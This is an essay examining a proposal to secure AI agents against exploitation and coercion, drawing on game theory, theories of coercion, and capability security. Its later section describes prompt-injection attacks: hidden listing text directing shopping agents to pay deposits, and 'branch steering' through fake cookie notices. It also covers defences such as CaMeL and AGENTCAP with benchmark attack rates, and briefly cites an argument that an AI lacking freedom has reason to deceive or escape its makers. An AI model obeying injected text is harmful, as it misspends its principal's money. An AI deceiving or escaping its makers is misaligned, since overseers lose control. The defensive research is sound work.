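# Whether securing AI agents against exploitation makes their cooperation safe

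## The proposal to secure each agent first and then let it accept only deals that benefit it

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. It reads web pages, writes to people and other programs, and spends money. The person or organisation it acts for is called its principal. Agents with different principals have begun to deal with one another, often without either side knowing the goals of the other's agent. One proposal is to make each agent hard to exploit or coerce, and then let it accept only interactions that benefit it. Supporters of this proposal expect the remaining cooperation to be safe, even among agents whose goals differ or are unknown.

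### Two agents and a bicycle

AI agents already buy from and sell to each other, at least on a small scale. Anthropic's *Project Deal* was a one-week classifieds marketplace for employees in its San Francisco office, with Claude models acting for both buyers and sellers. According to ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* (2026), 69 employees took part, each with $100 in gift cards. Claude first interviewed them about what they would sell, what they wanted, their target prices and how they would like their agent to haggle. Retailers on the open web are more hesitant about agents. Amazon blocks outside agents, and other retailers set different limits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). Mousicos (2026), in *Agentic AI*, takes the success of Meta's Muse agent as a sign that consumers want agents to make purchases.

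Suppose two agents from different firms are negotiating the sale of a second-hand bicycle. The buyer would pay up to $80, and the seller would accept anything above $50. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes each possible outcome by giving each party a payoff, a number for how good that outcome is for it. In this example, the payoff is the number of dollars a party gains or loses compared with no sale. A price of $65 gives each side 15, while a price of $78 gives the buyer 2 and the seller 28. Both want a sale, but the buyer wants a lower price and the seller a higher one. This makes it a mixed-motive interaction, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A party's outside option is what it gets by refusing the deal. If another seller offers the same bicycle at $70, the buyer's outside option is a gain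 of $10, so her agent has no reason to pay this seller more than $70.

Agreeing on $65 still leaves the exchange itself. Suppose each agent must send its half, the money or the bicycle, without seeing whether the other has sent anything. No court or reputation will punish a cheat, and the two will never meet again. Leaving the rival seller out of it, these are the payoffs:

| | Seller's agent ships | Seller's agent withholds |
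|---|---|---|
| **Buyer's agent pays** | buyer +15, seller +15 | buyer −65, seller +65 |
| **Buyer's agent withholds** | buyer +80, seller −50 | buyer 0, seller 0 |

The buyer's agent does better by keeping the money whether the seller's agent ships (80 against 15) or withholds (0 against −65). The seller's agent likewise does better by withholding, whether the buyer's agent pays (65 against 15) or not (0 against −50). So both withhold. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither agent gains by changing its own choice alone. It is also worse for both than the sale they had agreed on. Game theorists call this kind of game a prisoner's dilemma.

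Large groups can fail for the same reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* describes soldiers before a battle. A soldier has reason to run if he expects defeat, and little reason to stay if he expects the army to win without him. Each soldier can work out that the others are reasoning this way, which gives him a further reason to run, and the army may dissolve before the enemy fires a shot.

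### Where the proposal comes from

The book *Gaming the future* (Duettmann, Miller and Peterson, 2022) is the fullest statement of the proposal. The Foresight Institute, which supports work on nanotechnology, biotechnology and AI, published it. The institute's page for the book lists Allison Duettmann as its president and Christine Peterson as its co-founder. Mark S. Miller is a computer scientist known for smart contracts and for programming languages based on object capabilities (unforgeable references that carry the right to use a resource). The argument reflects their backgrounds and is about half economics and half computer security.

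*Skim the Manual*, the Foresight Institute's online version of their core chapter, describes a sale much like that of the bicycle. Bob considers giving ten shekels to an anonymous Alice for the promise of a gourd. Once Alice had the money, she would have no reason to deliver. Bob foresees this, so he doesn't pay. The chapter quotes Hobbes: "the bonds of words are too weak". Its remedy is escrow, an account that holds Bob's money and pays Alice automatically when she proves that she has delivered. If the $65 for the bicycle goes into such an account, the seller's agent gains $15 by shipping and nothing by withholding, so it ships. The buyer's agent risks nothing by locking up the money, provided the money is returned if no bicycle arrives. Nobody needs to find out whether the seller's agent is honest or what its principal wants the money for.

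Duettmann and her co-authors apply that idea to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue aims that are good for people. Much work on alignment tries to get the goals themselves right. The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, the book's chapter on AI, instead proposes extending the arrangements under which people already cooperate so that they also hold for artificial players with goals of any kind. Duettmann and her co-authors argue that if such players can pursue their goals only through voluntary interaction, in a world with many centres of power, then "we need not worry about their goal structure". They apply this to the drives to stay in existence and to acquire resources, which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro expects in almost any advanced system. Both drives look alarming in a machine that can take what it wants, but they see no problem if the machine can get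 resources only by offering something in exchange.

Much of the proposal depends on what "voluntary" means. The Foresight Institute's *Overview* of the book defines an action as voluntary if it depends only on the player's own internal logic, which leaves the player free to engage or not. For a person this amounts to free consent, but for a program it means only that the program's own code decided how to answer a request and no outside party changed the answer. The definition doesn't require consciousness or human-like wishes, so it can cover very different kinds of players.

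The proposal also requires a way to rank outcomes without adding up one party's gains against another's losses. Suppose a change would make Alice better off by 10 and Bob worse off by 3. The sum is positive, but Bob will still oppose the change. The sum also assumes that both numbers are on the same scale, which, according to the chapter, is likely to be false for minds with very different architectures. The chapter therefore uses a weaker test. Situation B is Pareto-preferred to situation A if at least one party prefers B and nobody prefers A. Each party judges by its own standards, and others need only observe what it chooses. This test is slightly looser than strict mutual benefit because it allows some parties to be left exactly where they were, rather than better off. The chapter measures a deal's benefits and harms against the current state of the world.

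Voluntary interaction also needs boundaries that others may not cross without consent, and Duettmann found a model for them in computer security. People have long had norms against violence, which protect the body, and norms of informed consent, which protect the mind. Programmers have encapsulation, which prevents the components of a program from reading or altering each other's contents. A component can only send another a request, which the recipient answers according to its own code. Security engineers add the rule of least authority, which gives each party only the rights its task requires. For example, someone sending a parcel gives the courier the parcel but not the house keys, so the worst the courier can do is lose or damage the parcel. Duettmann suggests that such boundaries, which already let very different people and very different programs work together, may do the same for people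 and advanced AI systems.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch came to boundaries from the theory of rational choice. His *«Boundaries», Part 1* (2022) presented them as a concept missing from utility theory, which describes an agent by how much it values each outcome. His later essay *acausal normalcy* (2023), on norms that civilisations might share without ever having been in contact, defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between regions, in physical space or in an abstract space such as cyberspace. Examples include cell membranes, skin, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means approaching it only in ways "gated on the consent" of whoever is on the other side. Critch says, for instance, that two separate companies should not have unfettered access to each other's bank accounts. Similarly, in the bicycle sale, the buyer's agent may make the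 seller's agent an offer but may not rewrite the seller's price list.

Critch wants to treat boundaries as more basic than preferences because an observer can often detect a boundary from outside, by how little information crosses it, but has to guess at preferences from behaviour. That suits a proposal meant for agents whose goals are unknown. But in the same essay he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey norms of this kind, and he does not offer such norms as a solution to AI safety.

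The book's proposal relies on security for enforcement. Miller appears to take this idea furthest. *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) interprets him as saying that the danger from AI comes from gross imbalances of power and has little to do with artificial intelligence as such. On this reading, safety comes from good security, since threats will always exist.

### The argument in four premises

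The authors of *Gaming the future* do not number their steps. Put in order, the case comes to this:

1. Engineers can secure agents against exploitation and coercion.
2. A secured agent can refuse any interaction that does not benefit it, and still cooperate.
3. The interactions that remain are therefore mutually beneficial, and suitable rules can bring them about.
4. A world of such interactions is safe.

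"Exploitation" in premise 1 means that someone gains at the agent's expense. Coercion means getting the agent's agreement by threatening to make refusal worse than it would otherwise be. A seller's agent that holds out for $78 does neither. One that hides an instruction to overpay in the product description is attempting exploitation, and one that threatens to flood the buyer's inbox unless she pays is attempting coercion. The proposal's case that defences are possible relies on protection that does not depend on how intelligent the attacker is. For example, a component with no access to a file cannot open it, however intelligent the component is. To get this protection, the proposal would build security into a system from the start instead of adding it last, as is usual. It also cites cryptocurrency software as a testing ground, because thieves attack it constantly and insecure programs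 do not last. The Foresight Institute chapter on AI adds that where AI systems control machines in the physical world, those machines must be able to hold one another in check.

Premise 2 combines the power to refuse with the capacity to agree. The proposal stresses that the right to cooperate means little without the right not to. It adds that leaving others alone is already the most common arrangement in the world, since most people never meet and most activities have no strong connection with one another. The capacity to agree has to come from tools such as escrow, contracts and reputation, which make a promise worth accepting. For AI agents, the proposal suggests a stronger tool, assistants whose code the other side can read. For example, Alice's agent is instructed to transfer her share of the work as soon as Bob's arrives, Bob's agent has a matching instruction, and each side can check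 in advance how the other's agent will behave.

If a buyer's agent rejects every price above $70, any sale it accepts is better for the buyer than the rival offer. If the seller's agent filters offers in the same way, every sale both agents accept is good for both parties, so long as each agent correctly judges what is good for its principal. That is the first half of premise 3. The second half is needed because, as the authors put it, voluntarism enables cooperation but does not by itself bring it about. The parties still have to find each other, settle terms and keep their promises, and the authors hope that AI assistants will make all of this easier.

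Security alone also fails to prevent some kinds of harm. A courier with no keys to the house can still deliver late if he benefits from the delay. The Foresight Institute chapter on AI therefore combines access control with other techniques for keeping an agent in line with its principal: choosing the agent carefully, inspecting its internals, explaining the request, rewarding cooperation and monitoring the effects. According to the chapter, techniques that can each be broken can be much stronger together.

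The last premise goes from single deals to their combined effect on the world. The authors are more cautious than the bare premise suggests, claiming only that, as a rule of thumb, voluntary interactions gradually move civilisation in Pareto-preferred directions. They call this tendency "paretotropism", by analogy with the way plants grow towards light. *Skim the Manual* (Duettmann, 2025), an updated version of the core chapter, describes the safety it aims for as "depessimizing as opposed to optimizing", that is, avoiding the worst futures without trying to pick out the best one.

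The argument covers two easily confused situations. A shopping agent serves a principal, so a deal must benefit the principal. The book also discusses future AI systems with goals of their own. Such a system is in effect its own principal, so a deal must benefit it by the system's own standards.

### The case for this order of work

The proposal puts security before cooperation because the possibility of force spoils bargaining even when nobody uses it. The Foresight Institute chapter calls this a Hobbesian trap. Bob expects that Alice may impose a change on him, so he considers striking first. Alice expects this and looks for a way to weaken Bob before he can, although both would have preferred to trade. If neither can profit from an attack, neither has a reason to expect one or to strike first. Voluntary dealing can then become a Schelling point, named after the economist Thomas Schelling,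 which is a solution that parties converge on because each expects the others to. Neighbouring states, for example, often settle on a river as their border. A party that departs from voluntary dealing weakens an expectation that it also depends on.

Proponents also have three main reasons for preferring this approach to one that begins with an AI system's values. The most general is that it needs no agreement on what is good. Philosophers still disagree about value, and proponents doubt that an answer that satisfied humans would carry over to other minds, or that anyone can predict what those minds will want. Caring for children evolved as a means to the survival of genes, but people came to care about their children for their own sake. Proponents expect the instrumental goals of AI systems to become ends in a similar way, but in systems with a different architecture and history, and in a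 larger economy that keeps generating new specialised goals. Capable systems may well arrive before there is a settled theory of value. A rule about boundaries requires less, and the researcher davidad, whom the compilation quotes at length, prefers the target "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings" to "human values" because it is far less ambitious and less idiosyncratic.

The proposal also resembles the way law and markets already handle dealings between strangers. The core chapter traces the history of exchange through the example of a cow. At first the cow belongs to Alice because it stands on her land, and she sells it to Bob by walking it over to his. Later she can take Bob's fruit today in return for a promise to deliver the cow tomorrow, and Bob can trade that promise to a third neighbour, Carole, for grain. Finally, money removes the need to find a three-way swap. Each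 step let people with less in common do business, and none of them had to approve of what the others did with their purchases. *Consider granting AIs freedom* makes a similar argument about law. It argues that an AI system with its own aims and no legal standing has reason to deceive its makers or escape from them. Legal freedoms would let it pursue those aims openly and deal with people to mutual benefit.

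A single AI system with the right values and the power to act on them would be what the book calls a singleton, one AI that dominates the world. If its values turned out to be wrong, nobody could correct it. The book sees danger well before that point, because several states have nuclear weapons. A state that believes a rival is about to gain control of everything has reason to attack first, even if the rival's system would never have worked. The book favours adding AI systems to a civilisation in which many parties limit one another. Its model is the United States Constitution, whose framers gave each office only the power its job required, set institutions against one another and accepted the loss of speed. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGI's* (2022), a response to the book, describes it as very optimistic in expecting a variety of AI systems to reproduce that constitution's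 checks and balances.

The authors say the proposal depends on no single entity growing too large. A small player among many has reason to uphold the rules, because they give it access to what everyone else can do, and the authors expect even very advanced AI systems to keep gaining from trade with people. But if one entity becomes nearly as big as the rest of the world, the shared expectation of voluntary dealing can break down. The authors want other powers to act together before that happens, and they cite the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, which ended the Thirty Years' War. The treaty let each state settle its own religious practices and named guarantor powers that any injured party could call on for help.

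## Exploitation, coercion and mutual benefit defined

The proposal depends mainly on the words "exploit", "coerce" and "benefit", all of which are loose. Saying that an agent was exploited may mean that it ended up with less than it could have guaranteed itself, that someone tampered with its software or reasoning, that someone threatened it, or that someone took unfair advantage of it in a deal from which it still gained. An agent can suffer any one of these without the others, and a defence against one may be useless against the rest.

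### The payoff an agent can guarantee itself

Game theory supplies the most exact of these meanings. A party's security level is the highest expected payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Write s for the party's way of playing, which may include tossing coins, t for whatever the others do, and u(s, t) for the party's payoff. The security level v is then:

v = max over s of [ min over t of E u(s, t) ]

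E stands for the expected value, the average over any random choices. The formula finds the worst-case payoff for each way of playing, then selects the way of playing whose worst case is best. Choosing at random matters when an opponent could exploit a predictable choice. Suppose an agent must keep $100 in one of two accounts, and a thief can empty only one of them. If the agent always uses the same account, it is guaranteed nothing, because the thief may know which one. If it chooses at random, it is guaranteed $50 on average.

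In the bicycle sale without escrow, suppose the buyer's agent pays with probability p. If the seller's agent ships, the buyer expects 15p + 80(1 − p) = 80 − 65p. If the seller's agent withholds, she expects −65p, which is always lower. This worst case is best when p is 0, so her security level is 0, and her agent secures it by withholding the money. The seller's security level is also 0, for the same reason. Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, use a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3/4 if both cooperate and 1/4 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and leaves the other with 0. The security level is 1/4, and a player again secures it by defecting. They call a strategy safe if its expected payoff never falls below the security level. Perfect safety therefore rules out cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, but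 a looser standard, epsilon-safety, allows a small shortfall.

A buyer who pays and receives nothing gets −65. This can only happen if her own agent chooses to pay, since withholding payment guarantees 0 against any seller. An agent can therefore always avoid this kind of loss if it understands the game and is willing to give up the sale.

The security level can also be a very low bar, because it depends on what others are able to do, including things they have no right to do. Suppose the seller's agent can flood the buyer's inbox whatever she does, wasting $30 worth of her time. Her security level drops from 0 to −30. If she pays $20 to prevent the flooding and the agent complies, she ends at −20, which is above her security level, so by this measure nobody has exploited her.

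### Subverted software and reasoning

An agent may also make a bad deal because someone has interfered with its decision process. A thief might copy its payment key, or a hacker might edit its price limit. Hidden text in a listing might convince it that an ordinary bicycle is a rare model worth $400. In *Coercion*, Kiener distinguishes coercion, which uses force or threats, from persuasion and manipulation. He also divides coercion into a physical kind, which determines what the victim's body does, and a volitional kind, which arranges the situation so that the victim chooses to comply. Editing the price limit is the closest thing in software to physical force, while the hidden text is manipulation.

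An agent that gives in to a threat, such as by paying to keep its inbox clear, knows it is getting a bad deal. Subversion can hide this from the agent. If an agent has been subverted into believing that the bicycle is worth $400, it will check whether the purchase benefits its principal, conclude that it does, and pay. Being free to refuse doesn't protect the agent, because it sees no reason to refuse.

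*Gaming the future* defines a voluntary action as one decided by the player's own internal logic. This definition excludes only some exploitation and coercion. A purchase made under an edited price limit fails the test, but an agent that believes a lie or gives in to a threat is still following its own logic. Aquinas and Hobbes drew the line in a similar place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion*, Aquinas held that acting from fear of violence does not make an act involuntary, and Hobbes thought that agreements extorted by fear could be valid. *Gaming the future* therefore needs another way to exclude threats, such as making the threatened act impossible.

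### Threats, offers and the choice of a baseline

Most modern work on coercion starts from a 1969 essay by the philosopher Robert Nozick. In a simplified version of his definition, A coerces B when A wants to stop B from doing something, A credibly announces a consequence that would make doing it less attractive to B than not doing it, and B holds back at least partly to avoid that consequence. This requires neither violence nor a body, so the definition also applies to software. However, it excludes threats that fail. Many theorists reject that restriction, as Kiener notes, and designers of defences have reason to agree with them, because an agent that refuses to give in will keep receiving threats.

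Threats and offers have the same logical form, in which one party announces that it will do something if and only if the other acts in a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a pharmaceutical company. Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline, the situation against which the proposal counts as making the recipient better or worse off. The proposal is a threat if, of the two announced outcomes, the one the recipient likes less is worse than the baseline.

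A robber tells a passer-by that he will shoot her if she keeps her money and leave her alone if she hands it over. This is a threat, because she would rather lose the money than be shot, and people who keep their money don't normally get shot. A travel agent who will supply a holiday only for $2,000 is making an offer, because people don't normally get holidays for free. By the same test, a seller's agent that demands $78 and otherwise refuses to sell is making an offer.

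Nozick described the baseline as the normal or expected course of events, which can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. For the robber, both readings give the same answer. But what usually happens can be a poor guide. *Coercion* (2026), a university ethics handout, summarises the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet is only making them a poorer offer.

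Nozick's own example shows the opposite error. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, regardless of what the slave has done. One day he promises to skip the next beating if the slave does a task. The proposal counts as an offer when compared with what usually happens, because the slave loses nothing by refusing. But it counts as a threat when compared with what ought to happen, which is no beating and no slavery, because refusing leaves him far worse off than that.

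This case would be easy to recreate in software. A program could flood an agent with requests every day for a month and then offer to stop for a fee. An agent that judges deals against its recent experience would see a bargain, but only because of the attack. *Gaming the future* measures benefits and harms against the current state of the world, and by that measure both the slave and his owner gain from the arrangement. A defender of this measure could reply that the beatings already violate the slave's boundaries. That seems right, but it judges the case by the slave's boundaries rather than by the current state of the world.

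Where the two readings conflict, Nozick used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the slave owner's proposal a threat. The philosopher Michael Gorr asked why preferences should matter only when the readings conflict. But if they always matter, an electricity company that cuts off customers who don't pay is threatening them, since they would prefer free electricity. Alan Wertheimer, whose book on coercion is the usual starting point for current work, sets the baseline by what ought to happen. On his account, a threat is a proposal to make the recipient worse off than she ought to be, often by violating her rights. It coerces her only if she also has no reasonable choice but to give in.

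Wertheimer's account gives the right answer in the slave case, but it requires someone to say what each party is entitled to. This is awkward for a proposal that is meant to avoid the need to agree on what is good. Proponents can answer that people agree much more about who is entitled to a body or a bank account than about the good life, and this may be enough for most threats.

The standard of what ought to happen does not explain why blackmail over a true secret is wrong. *Blackmail* (Berman, 2011) imagines an acquaintance who learns that a husband is cheating on his wife and demands $10,000 for his silence. The law allows the acquaintance to tell the wife, and plausibly morality does too. Telling her would therefore deprive the husband of nothing he is entitled to, so by this standard the demand is an offer to sell silence. The acquaintance need not have crossed any boundary either, if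 he simply saw the lovers in the street. Yet the demand is a crime, and most people think it is wrong. Berman observes that people ordinarily may threaten to do whatever they may do, as when a seller threatens to walk away, and may not threaten what they may not do. Blackmail is an exception, because the acquaintance may tell the wife but may not demand money by threatening to tell her.

Once the acquaintance knows the secret, a payment looks like any other voluntary exchange. If exposure would cost the husband the equivalent of $50,000, paying $10,000 leaves him $40,000 better off, and the acquaintance gains too. The legal scholars Douglas Ginsburg and Paul Schectman use an earlier baseline, before anyone has looked for the secret. In their example, a blackmailer spends $200 on research and receives $300 for keeping quiet about what he finds. He gains $100 and his victim loses $300, so together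 they are $200 poorer and the research has produced nothing of value to either of them. As Berman objects, however, this does not explain what is wrong when the blackmailer discovers the secret by accident and has spent nothing.

Nozick later suggested a test that covers both versions. According to Wysocki (2024), in *Blackmail Unproductive Exchanges Fraud and the Libertarian Theory of Voluntariness*, he considered an exchange unproductive, roughly, when the payer would have been better off if the other party had never had anything to do with him. That is true of the husband but not of someone who buys a bicycle at a price she likes. The test is too broad to serve as a general test for wrongful threats, because a driver who pays a speeding fine would also have been better off if the police had left him alone.

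The three baselines sort the three cases differently:

| Proposal | Compared with what usually happens | Compared with what ought to happen | Compared with no involvement by the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robber: your money, or I shoot | threat | threat | threat |
| Slave owner: do this, or I beat you as usual | offer | threat | threat |
| Blackmailer: pay me, or I tell your wife | threat, unless he would have told her anyway | offer | threat |

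### Unfair deals from which both sides gain

Suppose a woman is drowning, and the only boat owner within reach will pull her out for $100,000. She agrees and pays. She would have died without him, so he has not made her worse off, and unless he has a duty to rescue her, he has not threatened to withhold anything she is entitled to. Still, many people would say that he has exploited her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) uses this case in discussing Wertheimer, who drew attention to exploitation that benefits both parties. In such cases, the wrong lies in how the parties divide the gain. The woman is far better off than if no one had rescued her, but $99,500 worse off than if she had paid a fair price of, say, $500.

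Fair prices are hard to define, and requiring an equal split of the gain can give implausible results. A price of $65 for the bicycle splits the gain equally. But if a hiker lost in the desert values her life at $1 million and pays $1,000 for a bottle of water, she keeps 99.9 percent of the gain. A rule of equal shares would imply that she exploited the water seller.

The mathematician John Nash proposed the split that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over having no deal. For the bicycle, this again gives a price of $65, where the product is 15 × 15 = 225. At $78 it is only 2 × 28 = 56. But Nash's solution takes the no-deal situation as given, however it came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a traveller who needs cash after a burglar has emptied her hotel room. With time, she might sell her phone for $1,000, but the only buyer she can find will pay at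 most $200. She is desperate enough to accept $100, so the Nash price is $150. A threat that worsens the no-deal outcome can shift the split in the same way.

Wertheimer's own standard for a fair price is the one that would prevail in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side could take special advantage of the other's ignorance or desperation. John Locke reached a similar view in the seventeenth century. He argued that if anchors usually sell for 100 pounds, it is unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress 5,000. But he thought a merchant could justly charge more for corn in a town close to famine, because everyone there faces the same higher market price. Critics reply that a price isn't always unfair just because the buyer or seller is ignorant or under pressure. For example, someone who has forgotten her lunch will pay more for a sandwich than she otherwise would,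 but the seller has not wronged her.

Sometimes the unfairness comes earlier, in how the weaker party came to have such poor alternatives. The philosopher David Zimmerman imagined an employer who prevents anyone on an island from building a boat, then offers a destitute islander a job for very low pay. Zimmerman calls the offer coercive, because the islander would have done better without that interference. Others would say that the employer coerces the islander by blocking the boats, and merely profits from that coercion by making the offer. On either view, an agent that only compares the wage with its current alternatives will accept the job without noticing anything wrong.

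The economist John Roemer made the choice of baseline explicit for whole societies. He asked whether a group would be better off if it withdrew from society with a specified set of assets. A feudal serf would gain by leaving with just his own labour and land, since he would no longer owe anything to his lord. For capitalism, Roemer instead supposed that workers would leave with an equal share of society's transferable property. People who accept this kind of test can still disagree about who is exploited, because they disagree about which assets each group is entitled to take.

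Forbidding a plainly unfair deal can hurt the person the ban was meant to protect. If the boat owner is not allowed to charge $100,000, he may stay on shore. The philosopher Allen Wood warned that bans of this kind risk "consigning the vulnerable person to an even worse fate than being exploited". This worry draws on what philosophers call the non-worseness claim. According to this claim, making a deal cannot be worse than walking away if the stronger party had every right to walk away, the deal benefits both parties, both consent and nobody else suffers. Most theorists of exploitation are sceptical of the claim. Even if it is true, it might show only that people who walk away deserve more blame than they usually get. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* defends many of these deals on the different ground that the weaker party's consent is valid.

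The case for a ban is much better when the stronger party has no competitors and would still profit at a lower price. A lone boat owner barred from charging more than $500 will probably prefer $500 to nothing. Competing sellers have little room to lower their prices, so a ban may drive them away. Wood also suggested helping the weaker party directly, so that she no longer needs the bad deal.

Agents face the same dilemma. A designer who programs an agent to reject unfair deals in effect imposes a private ban on the agent's principal. The boat owner may lower his price if he believes that the drowning woman's agent will never pay more than $500, but if he doesn't believe it and holds out, she drowns.

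### What the rule still has to specify

An instruction to accept only mutually beneficial deals means nothing until someone specifies the baseline for measuring benefit. If the baseline is the agent's recent experience, it will pay someone who attacks it daily to stop. If the baseline is what each party is entitled to, the agent will refuse to pay the attacker but may treat the blackmailer's offer as a legitimate sale, and its designers will need a list of entitlements. If the baseline is how well off its principal would be had the other party never been involved, the agent will refuse both but pay the boat owner $100,000 for a rescue. Only a fair-price baseline would lead it to reject the boat owner's price, and that requires a theory of fair prices and a willingness to lose some rescues.

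The argument's first premise, that engineers can secure agents against exploitation and coercion, covers gains made at an agent's expense but not hard bargains from which the agent still gains. The third premise, that the remaining deals are mutually beneficial, allows such bargains. *Gaming the future* could accept this, since it aims to avoid the worst futures, not to divide every gain fairly. But an agent that is "secure against exploitation" in this sense may still get very little from its deals.

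Each of the four wrongs also needs its own safeguard:

| Wrong | How to recognise it | Example in the bicycle sale | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss below the security level | The agent gets less than it could have guaranteed itself | It pays, and no bicycle arrives | A strategy with a guaranteed minimum, or escrow, which makes paying safe |
| Subversion | Someone has altered the agent's software or corrupted its reasoning | Hidden text persuades it that the bicycle is worth $400 | Isolated software, few access rights, independent checks on the agent's judgement |
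| Coercion | Someone threatens to make refusal worse than the baseline | The seller's agent demands $20 or it will flood the inbox | Making the threatened act impossible or costly, or a credible policy of not paying |
| Unfair advantage | The agent gains, but less than it would from a fair deal | The only seller in town charges $79 | Rival offers, a better outside option, or limits on prices |

A safeguard against one harm rarely prevents another. Escrow protects the buyer's $65 from a seller who never ships, but if hidden text has persuaded her agent to put $400 in escrow for an ordinary bicycle, the seller will still receive the $400 once the bicycle arrives. Isolating the agent's software keeps intruders out but does not lower the price when there is only one seller. A second seller would lower the price but would not stop the first from flooding her inbox.

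## What secure computing and cryptographic protocols guarantee between agents

The proposal's first premise requires securing agents, and engineers have two main sets of tools for doing so. Access control limits what a program can do, and cryptographic protocols let parties who distrust each other swap goods, compare secrets or prove facts.

### A parcel without the house key

Suppose Alice is away and an outside company's delivery agent has to collect a parcel from her home. Her home software controls the front door, her bank account and a row of outdoor lockers, and the parcel is in locker 3. The agent should be able to open locker 3 and nothing else.

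Most operating systems decide whether to allow a request by checking which user it comes from. A program that Alice starts usually has all of her rights, so it can open any file she can open by giving the file's name. Security engineers call this ambient authority. A delivery agent running with Alice's rights could also open her front door.

Object capabilities build on encapsulation, which means that other programs can interact with a component, such as a locker or the front door, only by sending it requests. To send a request, a program needs a reference to the component, which it cannot guess or forge. The reference both identifies the component and carries the right to use it, so the system doesn't need to check which program sent the request. A program can have a reference from the start, get one by creating the component, or receive one from another program that already holds it. Without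 a reference to the front door, the delivery agent cannot send the door a request to open.

Alice's software can also limit the access it gives the delivery agent. It can create a small go-between that passes a single "open" request to locker 3 and stops working at 6 p.m., then give the agent a reference to the go-between. The agent may delegate the job by passing this reference to a subcontractor's robot. This is how capability systems put least authority into practice, since each party can pass on some or all of its rights but no more than it has.

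Withholding access limits the damage the delivery agent can do, but it doesn't assure Alice that the parcel will arrive. The limit depends on every reference she has handed out, including those she gave to other agents. If she has lent a cleaning company's agent a reference to her front door, that agent can pass it on to the delivery agent.

Capabilities also prevent a subtler failure, which the programmer Norm Hardy called the "confused deputy" in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a protected directory, where it kept statistics. A user without that permission entered the name of the billing file in the same directory as the destination for some output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. With capabilities, the user would have had to supply a reference to the billing file, which he did not have.

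### Prompt injection

AI agents are confused deputies on a larger scale. Prompt injection means placing text where an agent will read it and treat it as an instruction. A bicycle's description might include a line, invisible to human readers, telling shopping agents to send a deposit to a certain account. A language model receives its principal's request, web pages and emails as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell which parts are orders. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes this as a single planning channel in which every input has equal influence. If the agent also holds its principal's payment details, anyone who can steer its reasoning can spend the principal's money.

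CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), applies the capability approach to such agents by splitting each one in two. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. A planning model sees the principal's request but no outside text, and writes the whole plan as a short program. A separate model reads the untrusted text. It cannot change the plan and only returns values, such as a price. Ordinary software then runs the plan and enforces rules about which values may go where.

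For the bicycle, the plan might be to read the listing, extract the price and, if it is $70 or less, pay the seller's marketplace account. Hidden instructions to email the buyer's address book to a stranger have no effect, because the plan has no such step and the model that reads the listing cannot add one. But hidden text might still cause that model to report the wrong price or account. CaMeL's rules on values can prevent some of this, for example by requiring the account number to come from the marketplace's records rather than the seller's description.

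The drawback of planning everything in advance is that the planner must foresee whatever the agent may run into. CaMeL works well when the agent has a short list of tools with clear functions, such as "send email". Foerster and colleagues adapted it to agents that look at a screen and click, where the same click might log in or delete a file. The average plan grew from about 52 lines of code to 213, and from about 4 branches to 40, and roughly half the steps were fallbacks that never ran. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, the adapted agents kept at most 57 percent of the performance that leading models had without the protection. Some small open models improved by up to 19 percent, perhaps because the method made them check the screen before acting.

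The adapted version also left out the rules on values, since a click has no fixed meaning for a rule to refer to. This allowed an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Plans for browsing the web usually include a step for closing cookie notices. An attacker can put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement so that the agent, following its own plan, clicks through to the attacker's site.

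In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) argue that the underlying mistake is letting one model both choose an action and decide whether it is allowed. Their system leaves the planning to the agent, but separate software checks each proposed action against a written policy just before it happens. If the action passes, the software issues a signed token for that action alone, and a gateway checks the token before the action is carried out. In their banking example, a token for sending money works once and expires after 30 seconds, and the agent must have checked the balance first. The recipient must also appear in a trusted source, such as the principal's request, so an account number found only in a document the agent has read is not enough. An agent may delegate a token to another agent, but only for the same action and resource, with no more uses and no more time.

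They tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 attacked tasks in banking, travel and office work. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the share of successful attacks fell from 33 percent to zero, and the share of tasks completed without an attack fell by 7.2 percentage points. With the older GPT-4o, successful attacks fell from 46 to 5 percent and completed tasks fell by 3.1 points. These are good results for a modest loss in completed tasks, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers wrote the policies by hand from descriptions of the benchmark's tools and tasks, and the attackers did not adapt to the defence. Agents with different principals are run independently, and the researchers leave delegation between such agents to future work.

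Least authority is also hard to specify for an assistant that does many kinds of tasks. An agent that summarises an inbox only needs to read it, while one that tidies the inbox must also delete messages. Zheng and colleagues therefore have a language model draft short-lived permissions for each task, which a fixed program checks before the agent acts. Strict rules can also stop an agent from continuing its task. *APPA* (2026) describes systems that treat everything an agent does after reading untrusted data as suspect. Under such a rule, a buyer's agent might read one listing and then be unable to message anybody. APPA proposes reading untrusted data in a separate branch that can return only information of a fixed form.

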